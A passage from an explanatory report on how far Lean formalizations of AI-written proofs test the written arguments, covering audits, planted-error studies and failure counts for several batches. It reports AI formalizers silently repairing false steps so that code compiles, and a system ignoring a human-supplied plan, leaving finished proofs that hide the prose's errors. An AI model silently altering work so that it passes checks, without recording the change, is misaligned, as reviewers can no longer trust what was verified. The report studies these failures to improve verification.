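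On 25 August they withdrew the claim. The revised version of Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, explains that OpenAI's typeset manuscript did test for losses. The manuscript writes a loss as the symbol for a win with a bar over it, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. The counterexample was sound, but it refuted a formula that OpenAI hadn't written. The revision mentions no reply from OpenAI.

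So Chapter 6 is not a known example of a wrong written proof with valid Lean code, but the episode shows why the Lean code couldn't have settled the dispute. If the bar had been missing from the manuscript, the next line of the proof would still have required a game with a large chance of loss. A competent formalizer would have written the test for losses, perhaps without noticing the discrepancy, and the finished file could have been identical.

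Sienicki and Sienicki report that the Lean project for the chapter contains no `sorry` and relies only on the three standard axioms. They also compared the main theorem with its Lean version and found no obvious weakening. They don't describe how the Lean code proves the disputed lemma, but even a correct Lean proof of it would have shown only what the manuscript should contain, so they had to check the typeset page itself. Both the supposed error and its explanation came from reading, with some disclosed help from generative AI.

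They checked other parts of the chapter, without rebuilding the whole argument, and found no confirmed error. In one check, they looked for a hidden factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of winning every game in D. Since p can be tiny, such a factor would have ruined the exponential bound, but they found that it cancels.

In a later survey of assessments of all ten chapters, the Sienickis again found no confirmed error remaining in a main result. They single out Chapter 8, on the largest possible volume of certain convex bodies, as most in need of further scrutiny, because some of its analytic steps have been only partly reconstructed. The theorem has a Lean proof, so the open question is whether the written steps justify it. The survey isn't an independent audit, because the Sienickis organized many of the assessments and wrote some of them. Errors came to light in OpenAI's much larger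 release that October, when the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The article doesn't say whether any of these had Lean proofs.

### What Archon added and replaced

A system called Archon also departed from the proofs it was given, and its departures are better documented. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired it with Rethlas, a system that writes informal proofs. In about 45 minutes, Rethlas answered a question D. D. Anderson had asked in 2014 about two properties of rings by constructing a ring with the weaker property but not the stronger one. An AI verifier accepted the proof. Archon then produced about 19,000 lines of Lean in some 80 hours, and people helped only by downloading paywalled papers.

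Rethlas's counterexample is contained in a larger ring T, which consists of power series in x, y and z with complex coefficients, subject to the rule x² = yz. In its written proof, Rethlas asserted that T is the same as the ring of power series in uv, u² and v², which replace x, y and z. The rule still holds after the substitution, since (uv)² = u² · v². But a proof must also show that different elements of T remain different, and Rethlas gave no argument for this. Archon supplied one by working through the coefficients of the series.

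Rethlas also stated without proof that T has exactly as many elements as the complex numbers. A power series is an infinite list of coefficients, and there can be more such lists than there are coefficients to choose from. With rational coefficients, for instance, there are only countably many coefficients but uncountably many series. The claim holds for the complex numbers because there are 2^ℵ₀ of them, where ℵ₀ is the number of natural numbers, and

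(2^ℵ₀)^ℵ₀ = 2^(ℵ₀ · ℵ₀) = 2^ℵ₀.

Archon recognized that the claim depends on this and found the corresponding result in mathlib.

Ju and colleagues call the gaps that Archon filled non-trivial, but they also write that Rethlas left out minor details that a human mathematician would consider negligible. The second description fits these two omissions better. Both unproved claims are true, and a specialist would know how to prove them, so neither omission counts against the written proof.

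Most of the Lean code formalizes results that Rethlas took from human-written papers. One of those papers describes a long recursive construction in little more than a sentence and leaves the bookkeeping to the reader. Archon's first attempt to fill it in was wrong because it assumed that every set smaller than the set of real numbers is countable, which the usual axioms of mathematics don't imply. When later steps failed, Archon traced the trouble to this assumption and rebuilt the construction over several sessions. Anyone logging Archon's failed attempts would have to record this mistake as Archon's own.

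Archon also abandoned written arguments with no known errors. A lemma by Heitmann shows that a certain ring has unique factorization into primes. Heitmann's proof uses the theory of Krull domains, which mathlib lacks, so Archon instead used Kaplansky's criterion that an integral domain has unique factorization exactly when every nonzero prime ideal contains a prime element. The Lean file therefore verifies the lemma but not Heitmann's proof of it.

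The same thing happened with an AI-written proof. Before working on Anderson's question, Archon had formalized OpenAI's informal proofs of two problems from FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions hadn't yet been released. One step in OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 called for the residue theorem from complex analysis. Mathlib lacked the theory behind it, and Archon got the result from an algebraic identity instead. If OpenAI's proof had misapplied the theorem there, the finished Lean proof would not have revealed the error.

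Ju and colleagues spent about five minutes per FirstProof problem reading the top-level statements and key definitions, which they consider enough to certify correctness. That is reasonable for the theorems, but it leaves OpenAI's written proofs unexamined.

They also report an experiment on the last three proof obligations in the Anderson project, all connected with Heitmann's lemma. They made two copies of the project at that point. In one, a person gave Archon a written plan based on Krull domains, and it finished in 2 hours and 12 minutes. In the other, Archon got no help and took 3 hours and 43 minutes. The comparison measures how much a hint speeds up these three difficult obligations, not how long the whole proof takes to formalize. With one run of each kind, part of the difference may be chance.

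Archon didn't follow the plan, either. It kept to Kaplansky's criterion and used only some intermediate results from the plan that suited both approaches. Anyone who saw only the plan and the finished proof might have assumed Lean had checked the plan.

### A test with planted errors

These examples don't show how often a formalizer corrects a flawed proof. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* by planting errors in proofs and observing how AI models handled them.

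They took 244 problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition and course problems, and 500 from MATH-500, another standard test set. They then made 2,637 small edits. Some changed a number or reversed a symbol such as ≤ or +, in either the problem statement or the proof. Others deleted the justification for a step in the proof but kept its conclusion.

One of their examples derives 2x = 14 from 2x + 3 = 17 and concludes that x = 7. An edit changes the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep the false step, which then can't be proved:

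```
have h : 2 * x = 16 := by sorry
```

A model that silently corrects the step might instead write:

```
have h : 2 * x = 14 := by linarith
```

Lean accepts the second line, where the `linarith` command does the arithmetic, and nothing in that line shows that the written proof had 16.

Gui and colleagues gave the edited texts to seven models. Four were built to prove theorems already stated in Lean, two (ProofBridge and ProofFlow) were built to translate proofs, and one was the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of outputs that kept an edit made to the proof. It covers miniF2F and excludes outputs that matched neither the edited text nor the original.

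| Model | Changed number kept | Changed symbol kept | Deleted reason left missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

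The models usually restored what the edit had removed. In one MATH-500 proof, the edited text said to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² in Lean. The highest figure for deleted reasons, 42.6%, is misleading because about two thirds of those outputs left the proof empty.

The models kept edits to the statement more often than edits to the proof. ProofBridge kept 78.6% of the changed numbers in the statement, about twice its rate for those in the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro still restored the original in most cases, possibly because it had memorized or inferred the original problem.

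This is good evidence that these models tend to undo errors, but it doesn't show how often a flawed written proof is paired with a valid Lean proof. Gui and colleagues classified the outputs whether or not Lean accepted them, and Lean would often have rejected them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, produced fully correct formalizations for only 26.4% of the unedited MATH-500 proofs. The study also didn't test whether a model would report a correction if asked. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages a model to fix a false step.

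The planted errors are also easier to repair than those in the research cases. Anyone can recover 14 from the line before it, and many human formalizers would also treat the 16 as a typo and correct it, whereas replacing the map in Problem 650 took a new idea. Stronger systems can repair more, so they could hide more serious errors, but they may also be better at following an instruction to report their changes. The study doesn't test either possibility, since its largest specialized provers are small models and it ran each model once per text.

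### What a formalizer would have to record

Ju and colleagues provide a table that pairs the claims in the Anderson proof with the names and locations of their Lean versions, which helps readers find them in the 42 files of code. But the table doesn't match up the reasons for those claims. For instance, the row for the number of elements of T doesn't show that the written proof gave no argument there. The code for Heitmann's lemma is in a folder still named after Krull domains, even though the proof uses Kaplansky's criterion. A separate appendix describes these departures, but only as selected examples.

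A complete comparison would go through the prose one step at a time and record how the Lean proof treats each step. For steps already discussed, the entries might look like this:

| Written step | Lean proof | Consequence for the prose |
|---|---|---|
| The map φ in ChatGPT's draft for Problem 650 is injective | Proves this for a different φ | The step is false and needs the new φ |
| T is the same ring as the power series in uv, u² and v² | Adds a proof that different elements stay different | The step is true but lacks an argument |
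| Heitmann's lemma follows from the theory of Krull domains | Uses Kaplansky's criterion | The lemma is true, but Lean has not checked this argument for it |

The formalizer would have to keep this record while working, because the finished code preserves only what succeeded. Each entry should also quote the written proof exactly. Archon used software to convert page images of some of its sources into text, and such software can lose a bar over a symbol, as the Sienickis' did. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping an image of the page for every alleged error and identifying the exact versions of the manuscript and the Lean code.

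A formalizer's record of its own work could still leave out a repair. A stricter method would finalize the intermediate statements before the search for proofs begins. Ju and colleagues did this for the main theorem, with a tool called Comparator. A person reviewed a file of about 30 lines that contained the definitions and the theorem, with a `sorry` for its proof, and Comparator confirmed that Archon's project proved exactly that theorem. If the file for Problem 650 had also contained ChatGPT's φ and the claim that it is injective, Aristotle could not have swapped in another map unnoticed, because the claim would have remained unproved.

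Somebody would have to check that the fixed statements match the prose, which takes far more work for a whole proof than for one theorem. Even then, a system could prove a true lemma by a different route from the written one, and an error in the written route would stay hidden. To test how well such a record works in practice, someone could add a few known mistakes to a copy of the manuscript, have the system formalize it, and count how many of the mistakes appear in the comparison.

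## How often AI proofs fail: counts from large batches

Individual cases can't show how often AI-written proofs fail, because nobody knows how many proofs people have formalized in Lean without finding a problem worth reporting. Calculating a rate requires a batch with a known total. A few such batches exist, but people found most of the known errors in them by reading the proofs. The counts therefore give some indication of how often AI proofs are wrong, but very little of how often Lean exposes errors that readers missed.

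### Aletheia's answers to 700 Erdős problems

The clearest count comes from a December 2025 run of the agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. Its built-in verifier marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Feng and colleagues set 12 of these aside as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and people graded the other 200.

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
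| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row are valid proofs, but they don't answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Often the wording allowed a trivial solution, as it originally did in Problem 728. In other cases Aletheia picked the wrong meaning of a technical term. For instance, "convolution" can mean either of two operations on sequences f and g. The value at 6 is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = 6 in the first operation, and over all pairs with ab = 6 in the second.

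Eight of the 13 "meaningfully correct" solutions were already in the literature, and Aletheia itself had found the published solution in five of those cases.

The share of broken proofs was 68.5%. An AI reviewer had passed all of these broken proofs before people rejected them by reading. Most of the initial graders weren't specialists in the relevant area and they worked quickly, which Feng and colleagues admit may have made the grading noisier. The graders passed 27 candidates on to specialists, so they must have set aside at least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers, presumably because those answers addressed a trivial version of the problem.

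Feng and colleagues say they didn't rely on Lean because so little of the research literature exists in it that a system confined to Lean has far fewer tools for solving problems. They also say that many of the problem statements are flawed if taken literally. Even a perfect Lean check would have accepted all 63 technically correct answers. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

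The 68.5% comes from one system, built on the late-2025 Gemini Deep Think, working on unsolved problems. Applying it to late-2026 models or to easier problems would be a mistake.

### First Proof

First Proof is a challenge in which 11 mathematicians set research problems whose solutions they had never put online, so that no model could have learned them. The first round, in February 2026, had ten problems. In the organizers' own tests, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts reviewed them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

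OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February, after a week's work with a model it was still training. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six solutions (to Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon identified possible holes in at least one of the six.

The Sociable doesn't say which one. But OpenAI also issued a list of five likely solutions, which is the same as Pachocki's list of six without Problem 2. The Sociable treats the list of six as an update, though it could well have come first, with OpenAI dropping Problem 2 after somebody faulted the proof.

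Experts had thought a proof was probably right, but other mathematicians then doubted it. There is no sign that Lean was involved. Archon's Lean proofs for two of the ten problems did not test OpenAI's written arguments.

Ten problems are too few to support a rate anyway, and so are OpenAI's ten results from August.

### Refereed errors as a test for AI graders

First Proof released AI systems' attempts at a second batch of problems, with referees' reports on those attempts. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used this material in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* to build a test of AI graders, with 16 proofs and 24 errors that experts had marked.

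That is an average of one and a half errors per proof, but not an error rate for the batch. The test checks whether a grader can find known errors, so proofs with marked errors are the useful ones to include.

The test compares two ways of using a language model as a grader. In the usual one, the model reads the whole proof and points out mistakes. In pseudo-formalization, the model first rewrites the proof as a series of small modules, still in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are correct. The last step is to decide which objections are serious.

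Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an AI-written solution to a 2024 IMO problem. One lemma proves that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the non-zero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} has the first property but not the second, so the later lemma is unjustified. This slip is easy to miss in a long proof, but much easier to notice when the premise and the conclusion are next to each other in a short module.

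Lean requires the same explicitness, but here a language model still makes the judgment. The rewriting can also change the argument, as an autoformalizer can, so an optional step compares the modules with the original and patches any differences.

Barkallah and colleagues measure recall, the share of marked errors that a grader finds, and precision, the share of its objections that match a marked error. Running a grader several times and keeping every objection raises recall but usually lowers precision. Pseudo-formalization had higher recall than the usual method at every level of precision, both on the First Proof errors and on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the false steps after repeated runs, but pseudo-formalization raised fewer false alarms.

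The First Proof result is less certain than the other two because it rests on only 24 errors, so each one moves recall by about four percentage points. The test also includes only errors that referees caught, and more data of the same kind wouldn't remove that limit. If a grader found an error the referees had overlooked, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. Formalization might reveal such errors, but nobody has reported formalizing the 16 proofs to look for them.

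### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is by far the largest batch. It contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might have flaws.

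OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The three withdrawals therefore count as one known error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes it described include repaired proofs, corrected statements, and a change to an obsolete citation, so it isn't clear how many of the 14 had a mathematical defect.

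According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Accounts differ on who noticed the sign error. OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026), while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts. Both could be right if the auditors were experts or if an outsider alerted them. No account suggests that formalization exposed the error, though it might have if the audit included attempts to write the missing Lean proofs.

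Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and counting all 14 revisions as well gives 2.4%. These percentages reflect one day of scrutiny. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's checking must have been pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found a lot more by now. The argument has some force for the famous results. It has less for the rest, because a mathematician has to be able to follow a manuscript before finding a mistake in it, and many gave up early:

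- Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems.
- Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit wrote in *Slopocalypse*, a blog post from the days after the release, that people on X were already showing some of the proofs to be wrong. He didn't name the proofs, so they can't be added to the count.

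A Lean proof of a result doesn't show that the written proof is correct. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof in September 2026. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the 42% is the share of main results that Lean has confirmed. The share of written proofs that anyone has tested against Lean is unknown and probably smaller.

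OpenAI has said it will keep adding Lean proofs to the collection. Each new proof could reveal a gap in a manuscript that is already public, but nobody seems to have reported the results of the later formalizations.

### A proof in which nobody reported a defect

A famous AI-written proof, which disproves the unit distance conjecture, has been formalized in Lean twice with no reported errors. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had produced it. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. For example, nine points in a 3 × 3 grid with spacing 1 give 12 such pairs. The conjecture was that, for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The model constructed sets of points that exceed this bound for some δ.

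Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* outlines the construction, which needs larger and larger number fields (systems of numbers that extend the fractions). To show that there is always a larger field, the proof studies a group G attached to a starting field. If G is infinite, there is an endless tower of larger fields above the starting field.

The start-up Logical Intelligence formalized the proof with its system Aleph Prover, in 33,087 lines of Lean. It began with around 30 assumed results and reduced them to two textbook theorems, which it lists in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026). Write d for the smallest number of elements that generate G, and r for the number of relations needed between them. The theorems are roughly these:

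- If G is finite and has more than one element, then d² < 4r.
- In every case r ≤ d + c, where c is a number that depends on the starting field.

Together they can show that G is infinite. If c = 0, as it is for some fields, then r is at most d, so a finite G would require d² < 4d, which means d < 4. Any such field with d ≥ 4 therefore has an infinite tower above it.

Kevin Buzzard received the formalization on 26 May, six days after OpenAI's announcement. His post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* says it assumes a single profound theorem, which is probably shorthand for the two theorems it assumes. He found errors in the Lean statements of these theorems after Aleph Prover's first attempt, and the system corrected them in its second.

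Logical Intelligence doesn't say what the errors were, but even a small one could have made the formal proof worthless. If the Lean version of the first theorem had left out "and has more than one element", it would have applied to the group with a single element. For that group d and r are both 0, so the theorem would have included the false statement 0 < 0, and Lean accepts a proof of any statement from a false assumption. Aleph Prover introduced these errors, so they don't count against OpenAI's proof.

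A month later, on 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formalization that assumed nothing beyond Lean's axioms. GPT-5.6-Sol produced its 1.2 million lines in three weeks under his guidance. That is about half the size of mathlib, which Buzzard puts at 2.3 million lines.

Logical Intelligence's account, Buzzard's post and the short description accompanying the full Lean code in plby's *Erdos90* mention no defect in the written proof. But none of the three compares the Lean code with the prose, so a silent repair like the one in Problem 650 could have gone unnoticed.

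The proof was also unusually safe to formalize. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version that nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, had completed and verified by the day of the announcement. Few AI-written proofs get that much attention before anyone starts formalizing them in Lean.

A third Lean proof could easily be miscounted as a test of OpenAI's proof. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* has almost the same title as the benchmark entry for OpenAI's result and contains no `sorry`, but it formalizes a weaker theorem using a one-page argument by Alpöge.

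### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Nobody is required to report a repair. If 30 of 100 formalizations needed one and authors mentioned one repair in ten, the literature would contain three cases. A company that sells formalization has good reason to publicize a gap its system found in someone else's proof, but a company formalizing its own model's proof has less reason to publicize a gap.

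Formalizers' choice of what to work on also biases the counts. Many pick well-known results that specialists already believe, which makes errors look rarer than they are. Others turn to Lean because they doubt a proof, as the forum user with the natural latents conjecture did, which makes errors look more common than they are. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Whoever releases a batch of proofs has already selected which ones to include. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the 722 manuscripts whose results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). The published manuscripts don't show whether the model produced many wrong proofs for the remaining problems or mostly gave up. Aletheia's figures are more informative on this point because they include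 the failures.

The field also matters, because some subjects had very little background material in Lean. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* (2026), one of Axiom's staff calls algebraic geometry a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics. The company has since turned the Stacks Project, a standard reference on the subject of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

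Lean coverage of the October manuscripts also seems uneven. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 of them in number theory and found seven relevant to him and only one verified in Lean. That is far below the 42% for the whole collection, although one reader's selection is a small, informal sample. If proofs in poorly covered fields have more or fewer gaps than proofs elsewhere, a failure rate based on finished formalizations will be off by an unknown amount.

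### What data would give a rate

The most direct approach would be to choose a batch of AI-written proofs at random, before anyone knows how they will fare, and keep a fixed copy of each. Specialists would first read the proofs without seeing any Lean code. Formalizers would then attempt all of them and record every place where the Lean proof departs from the prose. Without the specialists' reading, the study would measure how many proofs have defects, but not how many defects formalization finds that careful readers miss.

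Unfinished formalizations would be the main difficulty in estimating how often AI proofs fail. Suppose formalizers complete 70 proofs out of 100 and find defects in seven of the 70. That is a 10% defect rate among completed proofs, but the other 30 may have stalled because the proofs are wrong or because mathlib lacks the necessary background. The rate for all 100 is 7% if the 30 are all sound and 37% if they are all defective. Somebody would have to examine the stalled proofs one by one to narrow that range.

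OpenAI's October collection could supply much of the material. At first, more than half of its main results had no Lean proof, but the company is adding more. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public. Anyone could therefore compare a manuscript before and after its formalization to see what changed. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing why the text changed, so each revision would need a note stating whether a reader, an AI reviewer or work on the Lean proof prompted it.

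OpenAI released statistics on the number of problems attempted, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* (2026) notes, but Sutherland wants it to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If OpenAI also published the rejected proofs, mathematicians could count how many look convincing and see which kinds of error OpenAI's own checks had removed before 6 October.
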